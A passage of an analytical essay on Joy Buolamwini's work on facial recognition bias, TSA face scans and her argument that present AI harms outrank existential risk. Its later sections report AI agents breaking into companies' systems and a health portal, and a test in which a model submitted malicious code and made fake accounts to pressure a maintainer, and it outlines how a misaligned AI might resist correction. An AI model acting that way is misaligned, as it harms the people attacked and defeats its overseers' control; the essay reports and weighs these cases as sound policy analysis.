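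Congress has still not passed the law Microsoft set as its condition, and Amazon extended its pause without an end date. Neither company's decision would have protected Robert Williams, because Michigan bought its search system from a smaller firm, DataWorks Plus, which used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. Those companies did not join the withdrawal. A company can also reverse a voluntary policy at any time, which is why Buolamwini prefers legislation.

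### How a repair caused a new harm

In January 2019, more than a year before it left the facial recognition market, IBM tried to correct the bias by releasing a dataset called Diversity in Faces. It contained about a million face images labelled for skin colour, age, gender and facial proportions, which developers could use to train and test software on a wider range of people. IBM took the images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, choosing photographs whose owners had licensed them for reuse.

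In March 2019 NBC News reported that the people pictured in IBM's collection had not agreed to this use of their photographs, and that photographers were surprised to find their work in it. The licences covered the photographer's copyright but not whether the person in the photograph had consented. IBM said it would remove pictures on request, but it had not published a list of them, so people had little way of knowing which ones to ask about. Some people sued under a 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting a person's face geometry.

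Illinois law prevented private companies from collecting face data without consent, although most states had no such restriction. Buolamwini was therefore wrong when she told the oversight committee that there were none in the United States.

In both of her 2019 House testimonies, Buolamwini reproduced a table from IBM's paper on its Diversity in Faces dataset to show that seven well-known face collections contained mostly lighter-skinned people. She did not mention how IBM had gathered its own images, though in May she cited the NBC report in a passage about collecting faces without consent. In June she warned that the usual response to unbalanced data is to collect more, which raises problems of consent, privacy and payment.

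Auditors need skin-type labels to compare error rates, but software that can assign those labels can also help police search for people by skin type. Buolamwini cited an Intercept investigation that found IBM had used footage from New York police cameras to develop video search by skin tone. Consent would have fixed how IBM collected the Flickr images but would not have controlled what developers later built with them.

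### Airport face scans

At airport checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses face verification, which compares a photograph taken of the traveller with the one on their identity document. Travellers may decline the photograph "without recourse", apparently meaning without penalty, according to the agency policy quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Rolls Out Facial Recognition at 84 Airports, Raising Privacy Concerns*. If they do, an officer checks the document by eye.

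To find out whether travellers knew this, the League posted a survey on its website and circulated it through social media and newsletters. Buolamwini and her co-authors analysed 420 responses about flights from March 2024 to early June 2025, covering 91 airports. Only four people said an officer had asked for their consent. Of the respondents, 55.5% had seen no sign about the right to refuse, and 74% said they had received no clear information about the programme. Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 did not, and 13 were unsure. Among the 174 who did not ask, 83 had not known they could, 48 said the camera had scanned them before they had a chance, 35 were uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences, and eight simply chose not to.

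The survey's respondents were not typical travellers. More than half had tried to refuse the scan, and many had probably heard about the survey from campaigners. The sample may therefore exaggerate how often officers treat people badly. It may also understate how many travellers don't know they can opt out, since the League's followers are more likely than most people to know. The results show that officers sometimes ignored the policy, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happened.

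News reports have also overstated the figures. Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025) says 74% did not know they could opt out, but 74% was the share who received no clear information. In the survey, 95 people, or about 23%, mentioned that they had been unaware of the right. The League itself says officers did not verbally tell 99% of respondents about the option, but it bases this figure on the four people whom officers asked for consent, and an officer could mention the option without asking for consent.

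The TSA replies that it posts signs and is clarifying the wording on its screens. It also argues that automated checks improve security and shorten queues, according to The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*. In November 2024, twelve senators from both parties wrote that the agency had given Congress no evidence of either benefit. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found in May 2025 that the TSA had not consistently applied its policies on notice and refusal.

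Bias is a weaker objection here than in policing. Citing the board's figures, Buolamwini and her co-authors report that the TSA's software missed 0.21% of true matches for West African travellers, the worst-served group, which was 1.09 times the average. False match rates varied more, by a factor of 5.36 between groups, but a false match at this checkpoint lets an impostor through and does not accuse the traveller of anything. The danger would be greater if the agency searched for faces on a watchlist. It already uses one-to-many identification in Touchless ID, a separate opt-in lane where it searches a gallery of people due to fly that day.

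The League's demand for a halt therefore rests mainly on consent and on the fear that people will get used to face scans. Buolamwini told Syed that familiarity helps officials claim that the public accepts the technology. The survey did not test this prediction about politics.

The programme has continued to grow. *TSA's face scan is two programs* (Van der Velde, 2026) puts the checkpoint machines at about 350 airports and Touchless ID at 65. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, reported that the machines' vendor had been able to extract images of licences and passports while fixing faults, without the agency's knowledge. The TSA could not confirm that the vendor had deleted the images, and it had not told passengers. The machines did delete images on time in routine operation. Refusing the face scan would not have protected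 travellers, because they would still have had to put their documents in the machine. Testing the machines' error rates would not have revealed the problem.

Travellers could still refuse TSA face scans in late November 2026 (Miller, *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, 2026). Members of Congress have been trying to pause the programme since 2023 without success, according to The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional* (2026). The rules are stricter at the border, where the Department of Homeland Security has been able to require photographs of non-citizens entering or leaving the country since December 2025.

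### Repair or prohibition

American law on face recognition is mostly local. San Francisco banned its use by city agencies in 2019, and Boston did the same in 2020. Maine has restricted most government use since 2021 but lets police request searches when investigating serious crimes. Virginia and New Orleans loosened their near-bans in 2022. The Illinois law applies to private companies, not the police.

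The European Union's AI Act is broader, though Buolamwini described it too generously when she praised it to Syed for keeping live face recognition out of public spaces. Its ban on live recognition, which has applied since February 2025, covers only law enforcement, and governments may allow exceptions to find missing people and certain victims, prevent an imminent attack or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. The ban does not cover one-to-one checks like those at TSA checkpoints. Police can still search recorded images, subject to separate duties that have not yet taken effect. The Act also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras.

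Audit requirements and Detroit's corroboration rule reflect the view that face recognition is acceptable if people control its errors. The city bans and the European limits on live scanning are based on the idea that some uses are too dangerous even when the software works. Buolamwini wants both kinds of rule, which is consistent because searching mugshots after a robbery poses different risks from a camera that identifies everyone in a square. But evidence for one kind of rule does not support the other. If campaigners ask for a ban because the software is biased, opponents can easily answer them once the error gap closes.

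Buolamwini's proposed moratorium would stop police use of facial recognition until lawmakers had adopted protections. The Algorithmic Justice League's proposed halt at airports would last until the public had debated the scans and Congress had approved them. The League says the benefits of an airport scanning programme should outweigh the documented harms and credible risks. It has not said what error rate, or what proof of better security, would lead it to accept the scans.

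## The argument that present harms should come before existential risk

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company chiefs signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the broader term for the chance that AI destroys humanity or permanently ends its prospects. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an excerpt from *Unmasking AI* published by MIT Technology Review in October 2023, Buolamwini argues that the harms AI already causes should come first.

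### The steps of the argument

Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems can already put people's lives in danger. Her examples include software that falsely marks someone as a criminal suspect and self-driving cars that track pedestrians badly. Neither needs superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of humans.
2. Systems that demonstrably harm people are "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real".
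3. People who rank hypothetical harms above existing ones draw money and legislators' attention away from the existing ones.
4. Physical violence is not the only serious harm. AI that denies people health care, housing or work can also kill them, only more slowly.
5. False arrests and wrong diagnoses therefore need attention now.

Others made much the same argument in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat.

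Buolamwini concedes that governments should ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and she backs the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She doesn't think this commits her to worrying about existential risk, since a weapon can kill the wrong people without being superintelligent.

### Probability, scale and justice

If a harm is real, its probability is one, but it may affect few people or many, and mildly or severely. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of AI doomsday on grounds similar to Buolamwini's. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

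If harms are measured in expected deaths, whether present harms should come first depends heavily on the probability of extinction. With eight billion people alive, a one in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, so a present harm certain to kill 1,000 people would be worse. At a 1% chance, the figure is 80 million. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Buolamwini gives no number, but she calls the idea that we are on a path to such systems "hyperbolic", so her estimate is presumably very low. The main disagreement is over this probability. Readers who share her estimate will probably share her priorities, which are hard to accept if the probability is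 5%.

The second reader also has a problem, which is that nobody can measure the possibility of extinction the way an auditor measures an error rate. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that in the pessimists' scenario, this possibility "dwarfs the significance of all other problems", so a small change in a guess can outweigh every wrongful arrest on record. Price's rule gives a good reason to investigate a possible catastrophe, but it doesn't determine what share of the money to spend on it, which also depends on how much good the money does. Buolamwini could have made more of the fact that auditors can check progress on present harms. They could confirm that the companies in Gender Shades reduced their errors within about a year, but nobody can check whether a year's work has made extinction less likely.

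Her better reply is about justice. Detroit's police owed Robert Williams compensation because they had wronged him, and they could not have justified refusing it because the money would save more lives elsewhere. Counting expected deaths also ignores who bears the harm, and Buolamwini is particularly concerned that AI's burdens fall on people who are already marginalised. This is a strong argument for making those who cause harm repair it. It is less help to a foundation choosing its next grant, since the possible victims of a future catastrophe also have a claim to protection.

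Buolamwini also sometimes favors acting before a harm happens. A ban on autonomous weapons, for example, is partly a precaution. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the general case that designers have to reduce a technology's risks in advance if it is likely to do serious damage before anyone can develop a remedy. The essay's caveat is that people are poor at predicting complex social change.

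### Slow violence

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung coined the term "structural violence" for the harm that institutions and social structures do by preventing people from meeting their basic needs. Buolamwini applies the term to cases where a hospital's triage software leaves a patient without care, a clinical algorithm rules someone out for an organ transplant, or software turns down borrowers, job applicants or tenants.

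The term helps because a count of deaths misses this kind of harm. If a screening program denies a man a flat and he later falls ill and dies, his death certificate won't mention the program. But landlords and lenders turned people away unfairly long before they had software, and an algorithm may be more or less fair than the clerk it replaced. Researchers would have to compare the two to find out how much of the harm comes from AI, and Buolamwini gives examples here rather than rates. Galtung's idea also doesn't favour present harms over future ones. If people permanently lost control of their institutions to machines, that would be structural violence too, on an enormous scale.

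### Sentience and the routes to extinction

Buolamwini weakens her case by describing the opposing view as a fear of "sentient" machines. The usual arguments for existential risk don't require sentience, which is the capacity to feel. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), describes two main routes to extinction, one of which is accident or misuse. For example, someone could use AI to design a pathogen. In 2022 researchers showed that a system built to find medicines, which was neither sentient nor superintelligent, could instead generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

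The other route is an AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system may end up with a slightly different goal. Whatever that goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on and gathers resources, which gives it a reason to resist correction. If it can also improve its own abilities until they far exceed ours, people may be unable to stop it. A critic can dispute any of these steps, but none of them depends on the AI having feelings.

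Swoboda and colleagues also complain that Buolamwini moves between weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them. The problem is worst with the term "x-risk". When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her about superintelligent AI, she answered that the x-risk she worried about was "being excoded", her word for being harmed by AI. The podcast Your Undivided Attention called its interview with her *Why AI Bias Is Existential*. A transplant algorithm can end one person's life, which is a grave matter but has no bearing on how likely humanity is to survive.

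### The challenge to the companies

Buolamwini thinks companies that claim to fear human extinction could prove it by not releasing the tools they say might cause it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* makes the stronger claim in its title.

At least one company has partly met the challenge. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic announced two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is open to the general public and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research, and they have to apply for it. This makes misuse harder but does much less to reduce the danger that the model itself has the wrong goals, because the public version runs on the same model. Keeping a model off the market wouldn't remove that danger either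 if the company kept using it internally.

A company can reply that if it stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. That may be true, but a company that cared only about sales would say the same, so Buolamwini has good reason to discount companies' stated fears. But her challenge tests the companies' sincerity, and many people who warn of extinction have no product to withhold.

### Testing the distraction hypothesis

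The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk draws attention or resources away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of it in 2024 with three online experiments on 10,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

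One group read five news headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter if they happened.

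| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
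| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they were testing many hypotheses at once.

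The frightening headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe but mostly did not change their concern about immediate harms. The exception was in Study 2, where people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce this result. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely. The paper's title is still a little too strong, because Hoes and Gilardi conclude only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

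Buolamwini's claim, though, is about money and legislation, and public concern is a poor proxy for either. A survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee with time for only one topic has to choose between extinction and tenant screening. Donors and lobbyists influence whether and how public concern becomes law. Years of news coverage may also change priorities in ways that five headlines can't.

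Concern about present harms has at least persisted through the extinction debate of 2026. Mollenkamp and Amistoso (2026), in *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day*, report a September poll in which about 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact. By then, data centres were becoming a major issue in the midterm elections.

Swoboda and colleagues broke the argument for the hypothesis into parts. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether existential-risk talk was the cause, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They thought ChatGPT was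 a simpler explanation for the investment boom. They also noted that tobacco and energy executives had dominated policy by playing risks down, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 while vetoing one on catastrophic risk.

They judged the argument largely unsupported but conceded some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from a dataset might do nothing to prevent extinction. Not all of them were neutral, since one, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Some of their evidence is also out of date. Newsom signed a narrower law on the most advanced models in 2025, and President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI, which they had cited for its attention to bias and fraud.

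They relied partly on indicators from late 2023, about six months after the extinction warnings made front-page news. The funding indicators are the most informative. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose. In a simple statistical model, more searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for the League and fewer about copyright. Of the policy indicators, the UK's AI Safety Summit fits Buolamwini's worry best, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international and national processes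 were the best place to address bias and misinformation.

These before-and-after comparisons can't settle the matter because they don't show what would have happened without the extinction warnings. Interest in AI was growing so fast in 2023 that the League's grants could have risen even if some money had gone elsewhere. But Buolamwini gives no evidence of diversion, and the history of facial recognition counts against her. When extinction became a mainstream political subject, Congress had already failed for almost three years to pass the law Microsoft was waiting for.

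### The charge of regulatory capture

Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author on Gender Shades, is more concerned with who benefits from the warnings. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), an interview published on 1 October, she called the warnings regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She argued that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei market their products as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. Two days before the interview was published, Musk, Amodei and other executives had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House.

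Her theory would predict voluntary standards. A week earlier, however, Altman and Amodei had urged the UN Security Council to adopt international standards, as Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) reports. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the programme that there were reasons to be cynical about the chief executives but that he thought their fear of losing control was sincere.

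In November Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that the executives' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and apocalypse if they don't. She thought they had stepped up this rhetoric as stock market listings approached, and were now using it as an excuse not to list. If listing and not listing are both signs of self-interest, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the charge. A company can also profit from a true warning. Gebru's suspicion is more useful for judging proposed rules, because one can ask whether a rule would make a company liable for harm without first deciding what its chief executive believes.

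### What is still hypothetical in late 2026

Left-wing writers who distrust the companies equally have drawn opposite conclusions. On 14 September 2026, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. The same day, Futrelle (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

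The events of 2026 have strengthened Futrelle's side. Democracy Now! reported that by late September, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had hacked into other companies' systems, and an OpenAI agent had got into the portal of Australia's public health insurance programme. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though no harm resulted. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

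Human extinction will always be hypothetical to the people discussing it, but AI systems have already deceived and attacked people, as those worried about existential risk have long predicted. These incidents also blur Buolamwini's distinction between present harms and existential risk. For example, an AI agent's break-in at a health insurance portal is a present harm by her standards, and her opponents can also count it as a warning sign.

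### Working on both

Nguyen, who has experience in AI safety and technology ethics, favours work on both kinds of danger in her review of Buolamwini's book. She calls the combination "sociotechnical safety" and wants developers to start with safe design instead of repairing bad foundations later. An essay in TIME compares AI to climate change, where governments must deal with air pollution and today's disasters while trying to prevent worse weather in future. Price adds that early decisions about a technology can limit later choices, so regulators who ignore either kind of risk make their own work harder.

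Some measures serve both purposes. METR's review was an outside check on a company's claims, which is what Buolamwini has demanded for face recognition since 2019. Other measures don't. For example, a set of photographs balanced by skin type can't be used to assess a language model's goals. Similarly, Swoboda and colleagues agree that proposals to prevent catastrophe by curbing ordinary human carelessness would reduce many risks, but they think someone still has to study the extreme scenarios, because humanity may get only one chance to respond to a superintelligence.

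Buolamwini's position has changed little since the book. In her January 2024 answer to IEEE Spectrum, she did not mention sentient machines and put more weight on weapons that can make "kill decisions", but she still brought the question back to people harmed by existing systems. In the interview on PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters* (2026), first broadcast in July 2025, she says people have to ask what kinds of technology they want in the first place. She was talking about facial recognition, but people who want to stop the development of superintelligence ask the same question.
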